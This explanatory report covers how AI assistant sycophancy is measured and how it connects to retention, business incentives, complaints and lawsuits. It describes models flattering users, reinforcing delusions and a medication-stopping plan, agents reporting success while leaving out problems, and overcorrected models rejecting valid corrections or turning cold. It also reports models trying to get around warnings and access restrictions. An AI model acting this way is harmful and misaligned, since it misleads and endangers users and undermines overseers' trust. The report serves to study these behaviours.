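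Real models differ in this way too. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's test, Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also accepted the same suggestions much less often when they came from a source described as reliable (27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5). Half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of those. It accepted suggestions from the reliable source only six percentage points more often than from the user, while the difference for Sonnet 5 was 20 points. On this measure, Opus 5 is mainly less willing to accept suggestions from either source, and is worse than Sonnet 5 at telling a good source from a bare assertion.

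Training can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, this made Llama-3.1 8B abandon correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but also correct its own mistakes 54 points less often when given a note containing the evidence. When they trained the model on both situations together, it abandoned correct answers 26 points less often and accepted evidence slightly more often. Even with joint training, the trade-off remained in at least one of the four question sets for every model.

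An overcorrected assistant may also give vaguer answers, which a test that counts only agreement with wrong answers would miss. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that an instruction against sycophancy reduced shifts to the user's wrong answer by up to 6.5 points. But with reasoning turned off, the instruction also changed about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers to uncertain ones.

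Coldness is harder to detect because the answer may be correct. Anthropic's "wet blanket" score, which covers excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies, rose slightly in Sonnet 5. Anthropic says this may be linked to the drop in sycophancy. Internal testers also described the model as cooler than Sonnet 4.6 in personal conversations.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured a larger effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their accuracy prompt reduced its sycophancy, but its failures to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the scenarios designed to test this. Across the eight models, about half of such failures were severe, while nearly all of the remaining sycophancy was mild. None of the models refused to change its mind when a user supplied good evidence, so in this test the prompt reduced warmth without making the models stubborn. A second prompt, which asked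 for proportionate warmth as well as accuracy, reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9%, with at most two failures of warmth in 110 scenarios. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

Pairs are useful in training too. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), each trivia question produces one example with a mistaken user and one with a correct user, so the model can't succeed by always disagreeing. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), by contrast, researchers trained a model only on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was right, and it learned to confirm wrong answers as well.

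Paired tests must account for what information the model had. If it can't answer a question on its own, a bare assertion gives it no way to judge whether the user is right. Testers can use questions that the model answers correctly on its own, or, like Ma and colleagues, compare an objection without evidence to a note with evidence. For advice, where there may be no right answer, they can pair the two sides of a quarrel, as ELEPHANT does. They also need to score tone separately.

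### When an improvement is real

A falling score can also reflect a real improvement. Anthropic's training on relationship advice was followed by less sycophancy on other subjects. Some of Ma and colleagues' models became better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, training Llama-3.1 only to resist pressure made it abandon correct answers 42 points less often and accept evidence about 10 points more often.

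A fix can also generalize too far. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a tiny set of a model's internal weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The model became less sycophantic in a wide range of new conditions and kept most of its other abilities, but it also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

Tests written after training are especially valuable because the developer can't have trained on them. After training Astra, OpenAI wrote a test of whether the model would respect warnings and access restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is good evidence that Astra's training carried over to new situations, but it isn't evidence about sycophancy.

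The most convincing evidence that a model has become less sycophantic would come from a test that outsiders write after training ends, covering a form of sycophancy that the training didn't target. For example, if a developer had trained a model to withstand pushback on facts, outsiders could test whether it gives both sides when someone wants encouragement to quit a job. They would also need to check that the model still agrees with people who are right.

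The developer would need a control model to show that the training caused the improvement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* describes one that was trained on the same prompts, but with random shuffling of which reply in each pair counted as better. Companies rarely publish anything like this for a commercial assistant. Without a control, a fresh test can still show that the assistant has become less sycophantic, but not why, which makes it harder to predict whether the next version will keep the improvement.

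## Retention, revenue and what users prefer

If an assistant becomes more candid and users leave because it disagrees with them, its developer has a reason to bring back some of the flattery in the next version. Retention is therefore a possible leading indicator of sycophancy.

A rise in retention points to more sycophancy only if users are more likely to return to an assistant that flatters them, and if the developer trains or chooses its models to increase return visits. Researchers have tested users' preferences in experiments. Evidence about developers' aims comes mostly from their announcements and from internal documents that reporters obtained.

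### Two experiments with opposite results

For the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and generally trusted the approving assistant 6–9% more. They also said they were about 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats.

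Conlon and Schwardmann found almost the reverse. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions and discussed six or seven of them with a chatbot, for about three minutes each time. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and chose whether to use the same one or a different one in a later conversation. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so each choice had a small chance of taking effect.

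The chatbot that the researchers had told to build people's confidence scored 0.07 points lower than the ordinary version for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, both on five-point scales. Participants chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval about −3.1 to +0.1), against an average of 65%. The experiment is good evidence that people weren't drawn to the extra sycophancy in these tasks, but it leaves some doubt about whether they disliked it.

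The underlying model mattered more. Participants chose GPT-5.2 again 5.6 points more often than GPT-4o, and rated it more useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that models are becoming more appealing without becoming more sycophantic. A company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 could see more people return for reasons unrelated to flattery.

### How both results could be right

The two experiments offered people different alternatives. According to their preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so the only alternative to approval was condemnation, whatever the participant had done. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

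The studies also differed in how sycophantic their chatbots were. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do with one that openly disapproved. Conlon and Schwardmann compared roughly today's level of sycophancy with a higher one. In their ordinary chats, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic chats.

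An invented example shows how one set of preferences could produce both results. Suppose sycophancy is scored from 0 to 100 and an assistant's appeal peaks at 60. Away from that peak, appeal falls by the square of the distance divided by 100. An assistant at 10, which condemns the user, loses 25 points of appeal, while one at 75 loses only 2.25. Comparing 10 with 60 would suggest that people strongly prefer sycophancy, and comparing 60 with 75 would suggest that they mildly dislike it. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly propose that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a developer could make its assistant somewhat more candid and lose few users. In the example, an assistant at 45 also loses only 2.25 points.

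The tasks are another likely reason. Someone deciding how to invest $1,000 wants a good decision and has little pride at stake, while someone describing a fight with a sister may want an ally. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more willing to use a chat on tasks with a correct answer and less willing to use one on moral tasks. The researchers caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's ego or identity is involved.

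In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk briefly with three versions of GPT-4o about personal advice, without telling them which was which. One version agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. Since a majority chose it over both alternatives, most people would presumably also prefer it to the neutral version alone.

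This makes it less likely that harsh condemnation explains Cheng and colleagues' whole result. But Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version was unusually neutral, because a second pass removed any validating language GPT-4o had included. The study therefore doesn't show whether people seeking personal advice want more sycophancy than today's assistants give them. To separate the effect of the task from that of the level of sycophancy, researchers would have to test several levels on both money decisions and personal conflicts.

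People who chose the agreeable version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Users' preferences may also depend on the kind of flattery. In two studies reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's intention to use a chatbot was almost unrelated to how sycophantic they found it overall. The relationship was positive for excitement (0.29 and 0.32) and negative for obsequiousness, or fawning (−0.18 and −0.23). A developer could follow these preferences by making its assistant more enthusiastic and less fawning, but that would not make it disagree with people who are wrong.

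All of these findings are about short-term preferences except those from one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). About 16% of the participants assigned to an assistant didn't finish all 12 sessions, and the share didn't differ significantly between assistants. This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't affect retention, because the researchers paid people to take part and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing.

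The best evidence from ordinary use is still OpenAI's April 2025 trial, in which people were more likely to return each day to the version that the company later withdrew. That version also differed from its predecessor in ways other than sycophancy. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that users reward some flattery when they ask for personal advice. The evidence is much weaker for other tasks, or for more flattery than assistants give today.

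### What companies reveal about their aims

*OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that internal company data showed ChatGPT approaching a billion weekly users in July 2026, a milestone OpenAI had meant to reach by the end of 2025. The October 2025 "Code Orange" memo, which set a goal of 5% more daily users, came while the company was behind on that target. These documents are stronger evidence of engagement pressure than a public announcement, because OpenAI didn't write them to impress outsiders. But a company can gain users by improving search, lowering prices or entering new countries, so the targets alone don't show that anyone was optimizing the model's personality for return visits.

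In January 2026, before it began testing ads, OpenAI said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge about time would be harder to keep than the company's other advertising promises.

Time spent, the number of daily users and the share who return the next month are different measures. OpenAI could therefore keep its pledge about time spent and still choose the candidate model that brings the most people back.

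A high trust score is also compatible with a sycophantic assistant, because flattery increased trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A company that chose models by how much people trusted them could end up selecting for flattery. OpenAI has emphasized trust in its own reporting. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) described its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience as strong. OpenAI published no numbers either time.

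Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument is sensible, and critics can hold the company to it. But it isn't evidence of how Anthropic chooses its models, and a company that sells subscriptions also gains when people come back.

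### What the usage figures show

ChatGPT's weekly user count is the longest public data series. The figures below come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), and the growth rates are rough because OpenAI reports round numbers.

| Period | Weekly users | Growth per month | What changed in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | 500 million to about 700 million | About 9% | OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic update |
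| July to October 2025 | About 700 million to 800 million | 4–5% | GPT-5 cut measured sycophancy |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to over 900 million | About 3% | OpenAI made its models warmer |
| February to August 2026 | Over 900 million to over 1 billion | About 2% | Ads began, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT |
| August to September or October 2026 | Over 1 billion to 1.2 billion | About 10% | GPT-6 Astra and the agents called dots arrived |

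The growth figures are consistent with almost any theory about sycophancy. The 2025 figures alone could suggest that flattery drove growth and candor slowed it, but the April update was available for only a few days, and growth kept slowing when OpenAI made its models warmer. Growth returned to its earlier pace in fall 2026, after OpenAI had introduced a new model and personal agents.

The number of weekly users also doesn't measure retention. If ChatGPT grows from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users over two months, it could have kept 95% of the original users and gained 250 million others, or kept 85% and gained 350 million. In the second case, it would have lost 150 million of its original users instead of 50 million.

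Companies that publish numbers regularly still change what they count. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, a billion monthly users in June, and more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) and Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). A monthly count includes people who visit only occasionally, so the June figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

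In February, OpenAI reported 50 million paying subscribers and, separately, more than 9 million paying business users. In December, it reported more than 100 million paying users of both kinds combined. The combined total grew by about 70%, though comparing the 50 million and 100 million figures would wrongly suggest that it doubled. The share of weekly users who pay rose from roughly 6.6% to 8.3%. This is evidence that more people find ChatGPT worth paying for, but it doesn't show what they value about it.

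Other disclosures are vaguer. OpenAI said early in 2026 that its user numbers were at all-time highs but didn't give the numbers, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Later that year it said ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that it didn't explain how it made the comparison. A company can nearly always find a growing figure to report if it can choose among weekly users, monthly users, subscribers, searches and images.

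Figures in securities filings should be more reliable, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But the figures are mostly financial, since investors mostly ask about money. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back.

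Despite its name, that rate gives almost no information about how many customers stayed. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. If six leave and the other four now spend $225 each, net revenue retention is 900%, although only 40% of the customers remain. Anthropic may well have kept a far larger share of its customers than that.

Slow revenue growth can also mislead, by suggesting that customers dislike a less sycophantic model when other causes are more likely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, puts Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 at about 45%, which was slow by its recent standards, and mentions that people disliked several of its models, including Opus 4.7. That model was about half as sycophantic as its predecessor on Anthropic's stress test for relationship advice, but the post attributes the slow growth to the models' practical quality, stronger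 competition and perhaps the season. Given how much of Anthropic's growth comes from large customers, that explanation is more plausible than a reaction against Claude's honesty.

### Other reasons people stay

People may return because the assistant improved, its price fell, or using it became a habit. The assistant's memory of past conversations gives them another reason to stay, because switching to a competitor means explaining everything again. Dots can now sign in to a user's accounts and make purchases, which would probably make leaving even harder.

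Memory features make it especially hard to tell whether sycophancy increases retention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. A new memory feature could therefore increase both retention and sycophancy, even if no user stayed because of the flattery.

Retention can rise when nothing about the product changes. Suppose an assistant starts with 1,000 users, and each month it keeps 90% of the 700 who like its style and 50% of the 300 who don't. In the first month, 78% of all users stay. In the second month, 82% of the remaining users stay, and in the third, 85%. The rate improves because the people who disliked the assistant have mostly gone. If they left because of its flattery, the rising retention rate will hide that loss.

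For these reasons, a published rise in retention should only slightly change one's estimate of whether an assistant has become more sycophantic. Suppose a company would report a rise 75% of the time if its assistant had become more sycophantic, and 65% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who started with a 50% estimate should then raise it to only about 54%. Both reporting rates are guesses, but the second must be fairly high for any product that is improving quickly.

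### Retention by model version

Retention figures would be much more informative if a developer randomly assigned users to different model versions and reported each version's retention next to its sycophancy rate. Price, memory and habit would then affect all groups about equally. The developer should count everyone it assigned, including those who left in the first week, so that early departures can't make a version look better. It should also score sycophancy on a fixed mix of subjects, since people who like a version may start asking it different questions.

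Comparing an old model with a new one still wouldn't separate the effect of flattery from that of usefulness, because the new model will probably differ in both. Conlon and Schwardmann solved this problem by testing each of two models with the same two sets of instructions, which let them estimate the effect of sycophancy separately from the effect of the model. A company could do the same with its old and new models, giving each its normal instructions for one group of users and instructions to be more candid for another. If the new model retains as many users with the candid instructions as with the normal ones, the company has little commercial reason to keep the extra flattery.

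If a company published only the comparison between its old and new models, outsiders could still learn something from the combination of results.

| Retention | Sycophancy rate | What it suggests about the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The company has a reason to keep the flattery, though something else may have kept the users |
| Rises | Falls | Candor seems affordable, so the improvement is more likely to last |
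| Falls | Falls | The company will be tempted to make the assistant more agreeable again |
| Falls | Rises | Commercial and safety reasons both favor a change |

If retention and sycophancy fell together, that would be the most valuable early warning, because it would come before the company had decided how to respond. GPT-5's launch may have been such a case, but OpenAI didn't publish how many users left.

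Large companies have more than enough users for such a test. With the same statistical standards as for the benchmarks, detecting a rise in retention from 60% to 61% takes about 37,500 people per version. Detecting a rise to 60.2% takes about 940,000 per version, so testing two versions would need less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The main difficulty is time, because a test of three-month retention takes three months and companies now often replace models sooner. A shorter test would miss flattery that people enjoy at first but later tire of, and flattery they slowly come to rely on.

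As with launch tests, a company should name the period, the users and the sycophancy test in advance, so that it can't pick the most favorable result. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep retention by version secret, because it would be useful to competitors. They could reduce that problem by publishing only the difference between versions.

### Subscriptions, advertising and agents

How a company earns money probably affects which kind of engagement it wants. Nobody has published a comparison of sycophancy under different business models, so most of what follows is conjecture.

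A subscriber pays the same price however much they use the assistant, while each reply costs the company money. Suppose a reply costs 1 cent. A subscriber paying $20 a month leaves the company $15 after 500 replies but only $10 after 1,000. If an ad-supported user brings in 2 cents per reply, the company keeps $5 after 500 replies and $10 after 1,000. Advertising therefore rewards long and frequent conversations, while a subscription mainly rewards whatever persuades people to renew. Flattery could also persuade people to renew, especially those who use the assistant as a confidant.

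How advertisers pay also matters. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* offers pricing based on views as well as clicks, and by August 2026 most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. Paying by the view rewards more conversation of nearly any kind, while paying by outcome rewards conversations that end in a purchase. An assistant might lead to more purchases by approving of a user's plan to buy an expensive sofa than by asking about the user's savings.

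OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, which include some of those where flattery could do the most harm. But comforting answers can still earn the company money indirectly, without advertisers influencing any answers. Someone who returns because ChatGPT comforted them about a divorce may see an ad the next day while asking for a recipe.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* expresses doubt that such promises will last. It cites a 2021 investigation that found Facebook still allowed ads that were fraudulent or harmful to younger users' mental health after learning of the problem. Altman defends advertising as a way to pay for free access and says Anthropic sells "an expensive product to rich people", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*.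 That is a good argument for having ads, but it doesn't address what ads give companies an incentive to do.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. In August it brought in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, about 2.5% of the company's total, which its chief financial officer puts at $10 billion a quarter. Subscriptions and business customers probably have more influence on its models today. If advertising's share grows quickly, that will be a reason to look more closely at how OpenAI chooses between versions of its models, well before benchmarks could show any effect on sycophancy.

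Customers may reward candor more in agent work than in chat. A company that pays for an agent to write software will eventually find out if the software doesn't work, however pleasant the agent was. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, and customers that large have the resources to check what they buy. But where nobody checks the result, as with a long summary of market research, an agent could please its customer for a long time by reporting success and leaving out the problems. Business customers might then reward this form of sycophancy, which has little to do with praise.

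The same underlying model often serves both businesses and consumers. Pressure from business users could make the chat assistant more accurate too, or the company could train one candid model and give it a more flattering personality in the consumer app. In that case, revenue from agents will be a poor indicator of how sycophantic the company's assistant is with people who ask for personal advice.

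## User reports, complaints and lawsuits

Most people who stop using an assistant never explain why. A few describe what went wrong in a forum post, a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit. These reports reflect actual harm more directly than any other signal, but nearly all of them lag behind the behavior, and their number depends on many things besides how sycophantic the assistant is.

### What each channel counts

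| Channel | What counts as a report | Usual delay | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Anything a user posts | Hours to days | Everyone |
| In-app feedback | A click or comment on a reply | Seconds | The company |
| Complaints to regulators | Whatever a consumer submits | Days to months, and longer before publication | The agency, and others after a records request |
| Support groups | A person who joins | Months | Members, and researchers they trust |
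| Press investigations | A case with records a reporter can check | Months | Everyone |
| Incident databases | A publicly reported harm or near harm | Weeks to more than a year | Everyone |
| Lawsuits | An injury for which a lawyer thinks a company may be liable | Months to more than a year | Everyone, once filed |

Social media is the fastest public channel, as the complaints of April 2025 showed, but nobody has a reliable count of posts about flattery. Regulators do count complaints, and the numbers are surprisingly small. Gizmodo asked the US Federal Trade Commission for a year of consumer complaints about ChatGPT and learned of 93. Some described mental-health problems, while others concerned subscriptions that were hard to cancel, fake ChatGPT sites and bad advice about feeding a puppy. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) includes one from a paying customer who accused OpenAI of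 keeping data it claimed to have deleted. The commission uses complaints to help decide what to investigate, but FedScoop could not establish whether the commission was using these to investigate any particular AI service.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive, records harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. It added 101 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 11 of those 148 under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, collects much more broadly, using software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. Its total rose from about 14,650 in early May 2026 to about 17,050 in mid-September, but that covers every kind of AI harm, including military targeting errors.

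The Human Line, a support group for people who have been through delusions involving chatbots, had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). In February 2026, a California judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down the first eight, of which five involve deaths and two involve minors. More have followed, including three that the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

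None of these totals measures sycophancy. Among the 11 chatbot incidents in the summer batch, only about three have titles that mention delusions or a chatbot reinforcing someone's behavior. Others concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks. The equivalent group in the spring batch includes an incident in which a Tencent chatbot insulted a user who wanted help with code.

### Why reports can rise while sycophancy falls

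The number of reports is roughly the product of four things:

reports = users × exposure × sycophancy rate × chance of reporting

Exposure is the number of conversations per user in which flattery could matter, such as requests for advice. In this invented example, the assistant improves a lot between the two periods.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Relevant conversations per user each week | 2 | 2 |
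| Sycophancy rate | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a user reports a sycophantic conversation | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| Reports per week | 100 | 200 |

Reports of sycophancy double even though the assistant flatters people half as often. The number of users also doubles, so the number of sycophantic conversations stays at 100 million a week. The increase in reports therefore comes entirely from people being more likely to report.

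ChatGPT has grown enough to cause this problem. It went from 500 million weekly users in early 2025 to 1.2 billion in fall 2026, so the sycophancy rate would have had to fall by 58% to keep reports level, with the other two factors fixed. The 69% reduction that OpenAI measured among GPT-5's free users would have lowered reports by only about a quarter. If users also became a third more likely to report, the number of reports would have stayed about level. Exposure has probably risen too, since more people now ask ChatGPT for advice.

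An incident's chance of entering a database also depends on what the staff have time to look for. Atherton warns against treating the number of incidents in a group as a measure of how often that harm occurs. The summer batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backward through the local press. Someone could cite the chatbot group as evidence of either a rise or a fall, because it grew from nine incidents in spring to 11 in summer while its share of the batch shrank from 8.3% to 7.4%.

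Entry dates are even more misleading. At least eight of the 11 chatbot incidents added from May to July 2026 had happened by July 2025, and the three about delusions or reinforcement all date from February to May 2025. A chart by date of entry would place them in summer 2026, by which time ChatGPT's default model had changed several times.

### Public attention

People are more likely to report a problem when they learn that it has a name. Ye and colleagues plotted worldwide Google searches for "sycophancy" next to a measure of academic interest in the term. Academic interest began rising in 2024, but the largest spikes in searches came in 2025 and 2026.

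The models' behavior did not change in step with the searches. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models found no significant trend after 2024, and GPT-5, released while searches were spiking, did better than GPT-4o on most of ELEPHANT's measures. Searches can surge after a real failure, as in April 2025, but also after a lawsuit about an old model or a news story about a failure or lawsuit. The searches also come from people who already know the word, and someone whose assistant has persuaded them that they have made a great discovery has no reason to look it up.

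The experiences of two men in the Human Line show how strongly publicity can affect reporting. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi and came to believe that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted authorities in the US and Canada to warn them about the security threats ChatGPT claimed he had found, so any record of those calls would have looked like a cybersecurity tip, not a complaint about a chatbot. Brooks later told his story to The New York Times. James, a man in New York State, was spending $900 on equipment to free a chatbot he thought was sentient when he read the article and recognized himself, according to KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). Both men now moderate the group.

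James almost certainly wouldn't have reported his delusion before he read the article. His case would have been counted that summer whether ChatGPT had become more or less sycophantic since May. Such delays are probably common, because people can't report a delusion until they stop believing it.

Publicity also makes one event look like several, so anyone who adds up news stories, database entries and lawsuits will count some people more than once. Michael Lines, a California man with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on July 1, 2026, over conversations with GPT-4o that allegedly fed a delusion and led to a suicide attempt. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) covered the suit, and the AI Incident Database had an entry on it by the end of the month. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that when eight states sued OpenAI in October, their complaints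 referred to the earlier wrongful-death cases.

### Complaints that newer models are cold

Some users complain that an assistant has become too candid, as many did when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. These complaints show that some people very much wanted the warmer model, but they are a poor measure of how many. The Reddit post about GPT-4o that drew 10,000 upvotes got about one for every 70,000 ChatGPT users, though most users never saw it.

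People are more likely to post about something they have lost than about a small improvement. Suppose 2% of users miss the old warmth and one in 100 of them complains, while 20% prefer the new candor and one in 10,000 of them praises it. Complaints will outnumber praise by ten to one, even though ten times as many people prefer the change. A better measure of demand would be the share of subscribers who keep choosing the older model when both are available, because it includes people who never complain. In August 2025, OpenAI planned to track this.

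The people who complain most may also be among those at greatest risk. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a person who had customized ChatGPT as a boyfriend, spent more than 20 hours a week with it, and grieved when it lost track of their conversations. Atherton classifies this as emotional dependence. On a forum, the same person might have expressed their distress by asking for a warmer model with a longer memory. A developer that treats such posts only as customer demand could end up reinforcing what harmed the user.

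Complaints about coldness and complaints about flattery can both be accurate, and both can increase at the same time, so subtracting one count from the other would hide both problems. An assistant might become curt with people in distress while still praising bad business plans, as Grok 4.6's low sycophancy and frequent coldness in FIGS suggest.

### What severe cases reveal

Lawsuits and press investigations can show what happens over months of conversation, which a five-message benchmark can't. For example, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication without medical supervision and praised her for refusing a blood test. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. It found that she had voiced concerns about the plan at least 158 times and that ChatGPT had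 kept reassuring her, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026).

If this account is accurate, many sycophancy tests would have missed the problem. Wan repeatedly expressed doubt, but the model kept supporting a plan that she had wanted at the start and that her doctors had not approved. A test of whether a model gives in to pushback would score this as independence. Testers could use the case to write conversations in which a user grows uneasy about something the assistant has encouraged.

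Researchers have begun to study such records systematically. An analysis of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people found that users and chatbots both contribute to a delusion, according to Tech Policy Press. The user may start it, but the chatbot acts as a "flywheel" that keeps it going. Chatbots showed signs of delusion in nearly half of the conversations, The Logic (2026) reports. The study is valuable evidence of how a spiral develops, but the Human Line supplied much of the data and all 19 people had reported harm. It therefore can't show how often chatbots reinforce delusions in general, or how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

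Severe cases also arrive late. The table shows four of the suits against OpenAI.

| Plaintiff or user | When it happened | Lawsuit | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | From May 2025 | November 2025 | GPT-4o, no longer the default |
| Michael Lines | March 2025, in the AI Incident Database | July 2026 | GPT-4o, retired in February 2026 |
| Bowen Wan | February 2026 | October 2026 | GPT-4o, withdrawn the day after she died |
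| Mathias Habib | January to April 2026 | October 2026 | Not named |

The gaps before a lawsuit range from about six to 15 months. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model for only about three months in 2026, so by then the company has usually replaced the model at least once. OpenAI responded to the Wan suit by saying that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That is a fair reason to doubt that the case predicts how today's ChatGPT behaves, but it is irrelevant to whether GPT-4o caused harm.

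The Habib case is a reason not to assume that the problem ended with GPT-4o. Mathias Habib was 15 when he died by suicide on April 22, 2026, more than two months after the model's withdrawal. His parents allege that over three months ChatGPT steered him from questions about Stoicism toward nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). An assistant that leads a user toward an idea isn't being sycophantic in the usual sense, so even if the family proves its claims, the case may be better evidence of other safety failures than of sycophancy.

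The AI Incident Database dates the incident in the Lines case to March 28, nearly four weeks before OpenAI's April 2025 update. Readers could easily connect the incident to the update because Reuters mentions the update in its account of the suit. One date in a database is weak evidence, but it fits the other evidence that GPT-4o was already too agreeable before April.

Courts have not ruled on these allegations. In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It is also hard to judge from lawsuits how common severe harm is. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users show clear signs of possible suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of 900 million users. ChatGPT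 may have helped many of them and harmed others, but the lawsuits cover too few of them to show the proportions.

Lawsuits come late, but they could still produce an early signal. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege a "sycophantic design", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). To support that claim, they will want OpenAI's internal records of how it trained GPT-4o and what its staff knew. If a court orders OpenAI to hand over those records and they become public, outsiders could learn more about its reward and release decisions than it has ever volunteered. The records would describe an old model, but some of the same methods may still be in use.

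### How each side can distort the count

A few hundred people who agree to post on the same day can look like a spontaneous wave of anger. They may be sincere, as many of GPT-4o's admirers were. Campaigns can also be covert. The AI Incident Database includes one in which China-linked accounts reportedly used ChatGPT to target US debates about AI policy. If a company trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, an organized campaign could affect both the number of complaints and the next model.

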